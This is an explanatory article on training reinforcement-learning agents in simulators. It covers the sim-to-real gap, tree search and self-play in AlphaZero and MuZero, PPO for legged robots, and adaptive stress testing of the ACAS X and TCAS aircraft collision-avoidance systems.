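# Training and testing reinforcement-learning agents in simulation, and why they can fail in the real world

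## Reinforcement learning, simulators and the gap to reality

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Researchers have applied it to board games, robots, traffic signals, recommender systems and medical treatment. In most of these fields the agent learns mainly in a simulator, a program that imitates the real environment by producing the next situation and the reward after each action. Engineers usually test the agent there too before letting it act on real machines or people. Simulation gives an agent far more practice than it could get in the real world. But the practice covers only what the simulator contains, and agents that do well in simulation sometimes do much worse after deployment.

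### A delivery robot in a simulated warehouse

Suppose a company wants a wheeled robot to learn to carry bins from storage shelves to a packing station, and an engineer writes a simulated warehouse for it to practise in. The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write it as five parts, (S, A, T, R, γ):

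- S is the set of states, meaning every situation the model can represent. One state of the warehouse records the robot's position, speed and battery charge, where the bin is and where the workers are standing.
- A is the set of actions: drive forward, turn, brake, lift, put down.
- T, the transition function, gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and action. Driving forward might move the robot half a metre with probability 0.99 and leave its wheels spinning with probability 0.01.
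- R is the reward after each step. Say the robot gets +10 for a delivery, −50 for hitting a person, and −0.1 for every step it takes.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Here it is 0.99.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Real robots observe their state only through sensors, so *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the partially observable MDP, which adds a model of what the sensors register in each state.

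A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. The return of an episode is its total discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, and the value of a state is the expected return from that state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

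The probabilities an engineer sets in a simulator can change which route a robot learns to take. Suppose the short route to the packing station takes 20 steps and the long one takes 40. A delivery without a collision has a return of 6.44 by the short route and 3.45 by the long one. But the short route ends beside a doorway, and if a worker steps out at the last moment, the robot hits them and the episode ends with a return of −43.13. When the simulator gives the worker a 2% chance of stepping out, the short route has an expected return of 5.45, and a well-trained policy will take it. The long route becomes better when that chance rises above about 6%, and at 10% the short route's expected return is only 1.48.

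### Why training happens in simulation

Reinforcement learning needs a lot of trial and error. *OpenApps* (2025), a study of agents that operate computer apps, points out that cost, safety and logistics often rule out doing this in the real world. An untrained policy acts almost at random, so a robot learning in a real warehouse would spend its first days hitting shelves. After each failure, someone would have to put the robot and the bin back where they started. A simulator can do this with a line of code. It also lets the engineer test two policies in exactly the same situation, which is impossible in a real warehouse. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time.

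Even on computers of the 1990s, simulation could be much faster than running a real robot. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) developed controllers for a small two-wheeled robot by artificial evolution, which breeds new controllers from the better-scoring ones. A single run took 1,000 evaluations of two trials each, at 20 seconds a trial. On the real robot, that would take about 11 hours of driving, and someone would have to reposition the robot 2,000 times. The simulated run took about 40 minutes on a workstation.

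Policies trained in simulation can perform very well in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues say that simulation played a key role in training drone-racing policies that outperformed human champions. Simulators can also be learned from data instead of written by hand. A learned simulator is called a world model, and it is usually a neural network that predicts the next observation. The robot policies in *World-Gymnast* (2026) train inside one.

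### Closed and open environments

The simulated warehouse is a closed environment, like chess, because its designer fixed all the possible states, actions and rules in advance. A closed environment can still be random. Nobody can predict whether a worker will step out of the doorway on a given trip, but the designer included that event and gave it a probability. An open environment can present objects, rules or events that the designer did not include. In the real warehouse, for example, a pipe could burst and flood an aisle, or the company could let another firm's robots use the loading bay.

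Even chess can be turned into an open-world problem. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes hypothetical games in which rooks and bishops swap starting squares, or every piece slides forward one square every three turns. For experiments of this kind, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, built a grid world in which experimenters can change the layout, the objects, the recipes for making things, and the available actions, their effects or their costs. They treat novelty as relative to the agent, and some of it is harmless. For example, the height of a lamp is a new concept for a robot vacuum cleaner but does not affect its cleaning.

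Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that the Markov decision process itself assumes a closed world, in which the environment after deployment is the one the agent trained in and will stay that way. They use the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which can be given a probability, and uncertainty, which cannot. A driving policy trained only in the United States faces a good deal of uncertainty when it has to drive in Britain. The distinction is controversial. Milton Friedman rejected it, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Even if that works for people, it is hard to extend to a simulator, because a simulator generates only events that someone wrote into it or that its data support, and in effect gives everything else a probability of zero.

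### What the designer has to supply

Domain knowledge is the information about the task that the designer builds into the simulator: the state variables, the effects of actions, the probabilities of disturbances, the rewards and success checks, and the starting conditions. A mistake in any of these is hard to detect by testing in the same simulator, because the test contains the same mistake.

More training in a simulator cannot fix errors caused by state variables the simulator lacks. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. A policy trained there represents a road with an ambulance and a road without one as the same state, so it confidently drives on when it should pull over. The paper calls this a blind spot, defined as a simulator state where the policy's action is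 unacceptable in at least one of the real states that map onto it.

The simulated effects of actions differ from the real ones in more mundane ways. Aljalbout and colleagues observe that robot simulators rarely model the battery, although a motor's torque depends on the voltage, which drops under load and as the battery ages. A warehouse robot trained with an ideal battery may pull out in front of a forklift late in the shift and fail to accelerate as it did in training.

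The 1995 robot experiment by Jakobi and colleagues clearly demonstrates why a simulator needs realistic disturbance probabilities. They evolved some controllers in a simulator with no sensor or motor noise. In simulation, one of these controllers turned exactly ninety degrees every time, circled the arena indefinitely and scored well. The real robot's turns were never exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off its circuit and hit things because the controller was blind on one side. Too much noise also caused problems. One light-seeking controller, evolved with double the real noise, relied on random jolts to move forward, and on the real robot it mostly jittered from side to side. For obstacle avoidance, the match between simulated and real behaviour scored 8 out of 10 when the simulated noise equalled the measured noise, compared with 6.2 with no noise and 6.8 with double. The researchers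 scored the match by eye, with five runs per setting, so the scores are rough, but the light-seeking task also had its best match at the measured noise level.

Rewards and success checks can depend on information that exists only in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues give exact collision data as an example. In a simulated warehouse, the simulator can register every contact between robot and shelf and deduct points for it. A real robot with no touch sensor on its side can scrape a shelf without detecting it, so its log would show a delivery without collisions.

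Even a seemingly minor change in starting conditions can make a model fail much more often. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm, using a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO. When only the arm's initial pose changed, the success rate of RIPT-VLA, which had been fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, fell from 97.5% to 36.7%, and that of π₀ fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. Newer models vary. The one in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds 96.2% of the time from changed starting poses, so the weakness is not inherent in such models, though its success rate is only 60.9% when the camera moves. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeds 96.75% of the time on the standard tasks but 60.77% from changed starting conditions.

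### The sim-to-real gap

To measure what such errors cost a policy π, Da and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

Here ψ is any measure of performance, such as the share of bins delivered or the average return. ψ_s and ψ_r are the policy's scores on the same measure in the simulator and in the real environment. Suppose a policy uses the short route because the worker had a 2% chance of stepping out in its simulator. If the true chance is 10% and everything else in the simulator is right, the gap is 5.45 − 1.48 = 3.97. A policy that takes the long route has a gap of zero in the same faulty simulator, because that route passes no doorway.

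The size of the gap therefore depends on the policy as well as the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" for the difference between the environments and "performance gap" for the difference in one policy's results. They argue that a simulator need not be perfect, since a policy can transfer well if it is robust to the simulator's inaccuracies. A small G does not by itself show that a policy works well. A robot that never leaves its charging dock has a gap of zero, because it delivers nothing in either simulation or reality.

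The phrase "reality gap" dates from evolutionary robotics in the 1990s. In 1992, the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned of a near certainty that "programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on real robots". In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues used "reality gap" in the title of a paper testing how far this was true.

Da and colleagues trace the gap to four places in the loop between agent and environment:

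- Observation. The policy receives different input in the same situation. The simulated camera is clean, while the real one has dust on the lens and low sun coming through the loading door.
- Action. The command is the same but its execution differs. A simulated brake acts at once. If the real one responds a fifth of a second late, a robot moving at two metres per second rolls 40 centimetres further.
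- Transition. The same state and action lead to different next states, or to the same ones with different probabilities. Oil on the floor belongs here, and so does the worker at the doorway.
- Reward. The simulated score omits something that matters, such as crushed goods, or it changes because of a mismatch elsewhere, as when the late brake turns a delivery into a collision.

This scheme has no separate heading for starting conditions. Wrong starting conditions change which states the policy practises in, but not how the environment responds. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same four headings to software agents built on language models, for which a tool that times out is a transition error.

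### Training as a stress test

Training also tests the policy, because it exposes failures. At first the weights are random and the robot fails nearly every time. After each batch of episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions followed by higher returns more likely and actions followed by lower returns less likely. The 50-point penalty for a collision at the doorway, for example, pushes the policy towards braking earlier or taking another route. The updated policy then reaches situations that the earlier one never reached, and fails there in new ways. This cycle of failure and adjustment repeats over millions of attempts. Game-playing programs often add tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before each move.

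The algorithm reinforces whatever raises the return, and some behaviour may raise it only because the simulator is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can perform very well in simulation by exploiting modelling inaccuracies and odd corner cases, as the robot with the perfect ninety-degree turns did. Unless the engineer also varies or repairs the simulator, longer training does not correct this and may fit the policy more closely to the error.

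To test a finished policy, the engineer keeps its weights fixed and runs many episodes. The fraction that fail is an estimate of the policy's failure rate. Failures during training don't give this estimate, because they come from thousands of successive versions of the policy. If the finished robot makes 3,000 independent simulated deliveries without a collision, the engineer can be about 95% confident that its collision rate is below one in a thousand under the simulator's probabilities, but the test doesn't show whether those probabilities are right.

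Engineers can make such a test harder by changing the conditions without retraining the model. *RoboSeed* reports that the model that had scored 96.75% on the standard LIBERO tasks succeeded on 80.03% of 10,030 altered versions, each run once. The alterations included changes to the lighting, camera, instructions and starting pose. The drop measures sensitivity only to changes that the testers thought of. Because these runs were also simulated, G(π) for a real robot arm remains unknown.

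## How tree search and self-play test a policy while training it

Training can expose a policy's failures only in the situations its simulated runs reach. In board games, tree search widens this range of situations by also examining moves that the policy alone would rarely play. Most robot policies learn without search, from hundreds of millions of simulated time steps.

### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

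Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a planning method that builds a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation and spends more of it on promising branches. In chess, each node of the tree is a position and each branch is a move. The tree starts as a single node, the position now on the board, and the program grows it by repeating four steps:

1. Selection. The program moves down the tree from the top, choosing a move at each node by a fixed rule, until it reaches a node with legal moves it has not yet tried.
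2. Expansion. It adds the position after one of those moves to the tree. The version in *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) picks the move at random.
3. Rollout. From the new position, it plays the game out with quick, often random moves and notes the result, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Many newer programs skip the rollout and use a neural network's estimate of the result.
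4. Backup. It carries the result back up the path it took and updates the average at every node on the way. If a node has 20 visits and an average of 0.50, a win raises the average to 11/21, or 0.52.

If selection arrives at a finished game, the program scores that game and goes straight to backup.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, where MCTS serves to find a simulated car's likeliest failures, give the standard selection rule. In state s, the program chooses the action a with the highest value of

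Q(s,a) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average result so far of taking action a in state s. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s,a) is the number of times the program has taken that action there, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. The square root is larger for actions the program has tried less often. In a two-player game, Q counts results from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is, so at the opponent's nodes the search looks for the opponent's best replies.

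For example, at a node with 100 visits and c = 1, a move with an average of 0.60 over 80 visits scores 0.60 + √(4.61/80) = 0.84. A second move with an average of 0.50 over 20 visits scores 0.50 + √(4.61/20) = 0.98, so the search tries the second move next, despite its lower average. If that average stays at 0.50, the second move gets 21 more visits before the search returns to the first. With c = 0, the search would return to the second move only if the first move's average fell below 0.50. The extra visits are worthwhile because an average of 20 wins and losses has a standard error of about 0.11, which is more than the difference between the two moves' averages.

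This procedure tests each candidate move against the opponent's possible replies. If the opponent has a strong reply, the search simulates it more and more often, and the move's average result falls. But the search can easily miss a reply that wins only through one exact sequence, because random rollouts seldom find that sequence and the search visits a reply less often after a few bad early results.

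### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play, training on games against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write its neural network as (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ stands for the network's weights. Given a position s, the network produces p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the final result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The search uses v in place of a rollout and includes p in its selection rule, so it prefers moves with a high probability, a high average value and few visits.

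The network starts with random weights. AlphaZero plays both sides of each game and runs 800 simulations before every move. The search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which are each move's share of the visits. When the game ends, the rules give the actual result, z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The last term keeps the weights small, and its c is unrelated to the exploration constant. Suppose a position has three legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search visits them 160, 560 and 80 times, so π is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The second term is 1.18, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network's probabilities equalled the search's. If the network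 predicts v = 0.2 and the player goes on to lose, the first term is 1.44.

The search usually picks better moves than the network does alone, because it uses evaluations of hundreds of later positions and exact results wherever it reaches the end of a game. Training brings the network's first choice closer to what the search found, so the next search starts from a better guess. The stronger program plays the next games, and their results show where the network's evaluations are still wrong.

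Silver and colleagues also added randomness to the training games to make them more varied. During training, AlphaZero picks each move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search visited it. It also adds noise to the network's move probabilities at the top of each search tree, so it sometimes tries a move that the network rates poorly. In matches, it plays the most visited move.

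AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played only Go and had a separate test built into its training. Each new version played the best one so far and took over generating training games only if it won at least 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this step and updated a single network continually. The table gives the published scale of both programs. The AlphaGo Zero figures come from course slides by Rose-Hulman (2024), an engineering college, and the rest come from Silver and colleagues.

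| Program and game | Self-play games | Training time | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | about 3 days | 1,600 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 800 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 800 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 800 |

For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, to generate self-play games, and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, and eight to the champion shogi program Elmo. It also beat Stockfish in matches starting from each of the 12 most popular human openings. Those matches are better evidence of broad skill than the self-play games, because people had chosen the starting positions. However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each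 game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

Silver and colleagues offer an explanation of why MCTS worked in chess, where programs using its traditional form had been much weaker than those using alpha-beta search. Alpha-beta search assumes the best play by both sides, so one badly overrated position can determine its choice. MCTS averages over many positions, so the network's errors tend to cancel out. But if the network misjudges a whole family of related positions in the same way, the average will be wrong too.

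### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to calculate the position after each imagined move. MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), searches without the rules. One network turns the observed board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and the reward. A third estimates move probabilities and value from the hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a position. Training adjusts all three together so that their predictions of rewards, values and search probabilities, up to five steps ahead, match what happens. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a chessboard or contain enough information to reconstruct one.

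MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It still played its training games in the true environment, which supplied each new position and the final result. Only the lookahead ran inside the learned model. In Go, the model still worked well when MuZero searched for 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training.

Search helped much less in the study's 57 Atari video games. Scores rose slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100 per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may be less accurate for these games. But MuZero also played well with a single simulation per move, so its policy may already have learned most of what the search could add. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

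### Thousands of simulated robots at once

A walking robot needs new targets for a dozen or more joints, often 50 times a second. It is usually trained with a policy-gradient method, which does no search. The policy network gives a probability distribution over actions, and the program draws each action from it. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each state. An action's advantage is the return after it minus the critic's prediction, and the update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

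The most common version is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, call the standard algorithm for taking robot policies from simulation to reality. PPO limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. It maximises the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A is the advantage, r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and ε is usually about 0.2. The clip function holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. Say the warehouse robot braked near the doorway, an action with a probability of 0.10, and the delivery went better than the critic predicted. The update gains by raising that probability to 0.12, but raising it further brings no extra gain from this batch. The program then discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated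 policy.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) showed how fast training can be when it and the simulator both run on a graphics processor. They simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Each copy took 24 steps between updates, so each of the 1,500 updates used 98,304 steps. The run took less than 20 minutes and produced about 147 million steps, or 34 days of walking for one robot.

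Recent training runs are larger. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) trained a humanoid using 1,024 simulated copies, with 24 steps per copy in each of 15,000 updates, for a total of about 369 million steps, or 85 days of simulated walking. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 32,768 copies and 10,000 updates to train a 1.8-metre humanoid to sprint, which took about 15 hours on eight graphics processors. A lighter build of the robot then ran 100 metres on a real track in 14 seconds without further training.

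Rudin and colleagues tested their policy throughout training. Each simulated robot had its own difficulty level, and across the levels steps ranged from 5 to 20 centimetres high and slopes reached 25 degrees. A robot that walked off the edge of its patch of terrain moved up a level, and one that covered less than half the commanded distance moved down. After 500 updates, the policy could cross slopes and walk down stairs but still had trouble climbing them. After 1,000 updates, robots had reached the hardest level of every terrain.

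A simulator used for training can be deliberately inaccurate, but one used to test a finished policy should not be, because any error can distort the score. Choi and colleagues tilted gravity by up to five degrees early in training, as if the robot were walking downhill, to help it find an efficient gait, and then removed the tilt. In simulation, the final policy used 6.8 to 15.2% less energy per distance than one trained without the tilt. On the real robot, the saving was 4.5%, which is within the spread between trials. When training also rewarded human-like motion, the saving on the real robot was 16.3%.

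### What training covers

A training run tests the policy only in the states it reaches. These depend on the designer's starting conditions, the current policy's choices, any opponent's choices, and the simulator's chance events. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) adds positions that it examines but does not play. Common states are visited millions of times, while others are visited only once.

A policy's own behaviour limits the situations it trains on. PPO tries only actions drawn from the current policy, so if the warehouse robot comes to take the long route nearly every time, it collects almost no new information about the doorway. Skills it no longer practises can also decay as the weights change, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, Rudin and colleagues sent robots that had finished the hardest level back to a random one. For policies that train inside a learned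 model, Murphy (2025) recommends in *Reinforcement Learning* that simulated runs start from many different points along real trajectories, because runs that all begin at the initial state cover too few situations.

In self-play, the opponent uses the same network as the agent, so it has the same habits. If the network wrongly rates a kind of position as bad for the side that could bring it about, neither side will play towards it, and the games will rarely correct the mistake. The noise in AlphaZero's search can lead it to try a single odd move, but will almost never produce a plan that needs ten odd moves in a row. An opponent trained to look for such plans can find them, as attacks on the Go program KataGo later showed.

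A policy gets little practice with rare events even when the simulator includes them. The 147 million steps in the run by Rudin and colleagues would make about 147,000 full episodes of 20 seconds each. An event with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per episode would come up once or twice in such a run on average, with a 23% chance of never coming up. One or two examples would barely change the policy, and if they came early, the finished policy would not have been tested on the event. Designers can make an important case more common in training than in reality. Seo and colleagues set the commanded speed to zero 20% of the time so that their humanoids would learn to stand still instead of stepping on the spot.

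Training tests a policy only within the ranges its designer sets. Huang and colleagues raised the commanded speed to 5.5 metres per second during training and gave the simulated robots random shoves of up to 1 metre per second. In later simulated tests with 1-metre-per-second shoves, the policy recovered every time at 5.5 metres per second. At 6.5 metres per second it could still hold its speed, but it recovered from only 28 of 50 backward shoves and 36 of 50 sideways ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the motors, which were close to their torque limits. Lack of practice at that speed may also have contributed, and the test cannot separate the two causes. A test of speed alone would have missed the weakness. The training ground was also only mildly uneven, and the researchers say the robot would need sensors for its surroundings before it could handle stairs.

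### Why a chess simulator is exact and a robot's is not

Go and chess programs have untested positions too, but their simulators compute the consequences of every move correctly. The rules define chess and fully determine the position after each legal move, so a program that implements them correctly has the same transition function as a game on a physical board. Both players see the whole position, and the rules determine the result. The training setup can still differ slightly from the real game, as when AlphaZero's chess and shogi games ended as draws if they went past a maximum length.

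A robot has no such rulebook. Its designers must measure or estimate friction, masses and delays, and simplify the physics enough to compute it quickly. ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, which Rudin and colleagues found hard to model, so they used a neural network to predict the torques. Their simulator advanced in steps of five milliseconds. To save computing time, it checked for contact only at the feet, shanks, knees and body, so a simulated thigh could pass through the edge of a stair. Huang and colleagues drew their motors' delay at random between 0 and 20 milliseconds.

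The robot's knowledge of its surroundings is also approximate. In simulation, ANYmal's policy received 108 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground, with random noise added. The real robot had to build its height map from laser scans. Rudin and colleagues describe this map as "far from perfect" and report that the policy was less robust in reality than in simulation. Most of the problems occurred at high speed, so they limited the real robot to 0.6 metres per second, compared with 0.75 in the simulation tests.

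Differences between the simulator and the real world also affect search. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) point out that MCTS often relies on the two having identical dynamics. They propose a version that plans for the worst case within a set range of model errors, which ordinary MCTS does not do. More search gives a better estimate of a move's true value when the simulator is exact, but when it is faulty, more search can settle on an action that works only in the simulator, just as longer training can.

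For robots, the remaining errors often appear only on the hardware. Seo and colleagues describe the usual routine, in which engineers train a policy in simulation, run it on the robot, find mismatches such as unmodelled dynamics or inaccurate sensors, correct the simulator and train again until the policy is reliable. They want faster training mainly to shorten each round of this cycle. Using methods that reuse old experience, which PPO discards, they needed only 15 minutes on one graphics processor to train a humanoid to walk.

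## Using search to find a system's most likely failures

Running a finished policy many times under the simulator's ordinary probabilities finds rare failures slowly. If the warehouse robot fails once in 100,000 deliveries, it takes about 300,000 simulated deliveries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Adaptive stress testing (AST) speeds this up by applying reinforcement learning to the environment instead of the robot. The system under test stays fixed, while a second agent, the adversary, chooses disturbances such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or other people's movements, and earns more reward when the system fails.

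The method dates from *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015). *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes it in full and reports its use on prototypes of a new aircraft collision-avoidance system.

### The adversary's objective and reward

An adversary with enough freedom can nearly always cause a failure. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. They therefore search for the most likely failure. Let s_t be the state of the simulator at step t, x_t the disturbance at that step, and p(x_t | s_t) the probability (or probability density) that the disturbance model gives it. The adversary chooses the disturbances that maximise the product

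p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1})

subject to the final state, s_T, being a failure. To turn this into a reinforcement-learning problem, the adversary receives these rewards:

- log p(x_t | s_t) at each step before the end.
- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure.
- −d if the run ends without one. Here d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

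The logarithms are needed because reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, while the probability of a path is a product. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and it rises whenever the product rises, so the path with the largest sum is also the most probable. Suppose the warehouse robot hits someone if a worker steps out, which has a probability of 0.02, or if the floor is wet and the brake is late, each with a probability of 0.1. If everything else is certain, the two paths have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. Their logarithms are about −3.91 and −2.303 − 2.303 ≈ −4.61, so the first path still ranks higher. The discount factor has to be 1, because otherwise later disturbances would count for less than earlier ones.

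The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failures, since a near miss gets a higher reward than a wide one. But a failure has to get a much higher reward than a near miss. If R_E is zero and the robot misses the worker by two metres, the penalty is only 2, while the penalty for the most likely collision is 3.91, so the adversary would choose the miss. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, say that R_E is generally set to zero, in which case the penalty for missing has to be large. In Koren and Kochenderfer's driving simulator, the penalty for a run without a collision is 100,000, plus 10,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian.

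All failures earn the same R_E, however severe they are. After the search finds one, it can improve its reward only by finding a more likely failure.

### Controlling only the random seed

Many simulators don't let a tester read their internal state or set each disturbance directly. Lee and colleagues received the collision-avoidance system as a compiled program with hidden state, so they developed a version of AST that controls only the simulator's random seed. A seed is the starting value of a pseudorandom number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers.

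At each step, the adversary gives the simulator a seed. The simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from its own disturbance model and moves to the next state. It then returns the disturbance's likelihood, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred, which is all the adversary needs to calculate its reward.

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) in which each branch is a seed and each node is the sequence of seeds leading to it. To return to a node, the program resets the simulator and replays that sequence. The program can't try every seed at every node, so it adds a new one only while the node has fewer than kN^α seeds, where N is its number of visits. Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits. The program also records the best path found so far, because that path often occurs in a random rollout and would otherwise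 be lost.

This makes AST easy to attach to existing software. But neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so if one gust of wind nearly causes a crash, the search has no direct way to try a slightly stronger gust.

Moss and colleagues point out that the simulator must report the probability of each transition, so the tester may need access to the environment's code. Only the system under test can be a complete black box. They tested the part of a commercial flight management system that predicts an aircraft's path from its flight plan, while the system was still in development. AST found more failures, and more likely ones, than plain random sampling or the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the inputs that came closest to failure.

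### Near collisions with ACAS X

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. For many years this was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Its successor, ACAS X, became an accepted standard in September 2018. Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X prototypes for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

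They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The miss distance was how far apart the aircraft were at their closest point. A statistical model built from radar data supplied the starting positions and the probabilities of the pilots' manoeuvres. The adversary controlled those manoeuvres, except that a pilot responding to an instruction climbed or descended as the system directed.

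In two-aircraft encounters, the search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions, with 2,000 simulated runs per position. Plain Monte Carlo sampling found none in the same computing time. For the other 82 starting positions, nobody knows whether a near collision was impossible or the search missed it.

In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude just after the system told one pilot to climb but before that pilot responded. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then started climbing towards it. The system later reversed its instruction, but the reversal came too late because the pilot took time to respond.

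With three aircraft, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. These starts came from a different model, which placed the aircraft on a circle and pointed them at its centre, so the increase from 18 to 25 doesn't measure the effect of adding an aircraft.

Some of the three-aircraft failures exposed a fault in how the systems coordinate. Collision-avoidance systems exchange messages in pairs to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. With three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally it stays level while the others fly above or below it. In these failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same vertical-speed instruction. They followed it and kept closing horizontally without gaining any vertical separation. The search found this design fault without any information about the system's internal logic.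 The ACAS X developers already knew about the fault, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

A new system can be safer overall and still fail in situations that the old one handled. To find such cases, Lee and colleagues developed differential adaptive stress testing, which runs the system under test and a baseline in two parallel simulators with the same seeds. The adversary gains R_E if the tested system fails and loses R_E if the baseline fails. If neither fails, it receives the baseline's miss distance minus the tested system's. Its reward at each step also includes the log-likelihoods from both simulators.

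They ran the search from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each, for a total of 27,000. With ACAS X under test and TCAS as the baseline, 28 paths from 10 starting positions contained near collisions. With the roles reversed, 39 paths from 22 starting positions did. It is better to compare the number of starting positions, because paths from the same start may be slight variations on one failure. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. This result alone only weakly favours ACAS X, but studies using ordinary random sampling also found it to be safer.

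The failures also help show how the systems differ. ACAS X gives its instructions later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, an aircraft was turning and climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and ACAS X's instruction to level off came too late. In the same encounter, TCAS instructed both aircraft earlier and kept them apart.

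TCAS failed in other ways. In one case, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS gave its first instructions just as they crossed in altitude. Following those instructions brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed the instructions, but the aircraft crossed in altitude again before the pilots responded. Following the reversed instructions made them cross a third time, and they nearly collided as they did.

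### Why a path's density is not a failure rate

Lee and colleagues report a probability density for each failure they describe. For one of the two-aircraft near collisions, it is 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The disturbances include continuous quantities such as acceleration, and the probability of any exact value of a continuous quantity is zero. A density gives probability per unit, so its value depends on the units, and this figure doesn't mean that one encounter in about 10¹⁷ ends in such a near collision.

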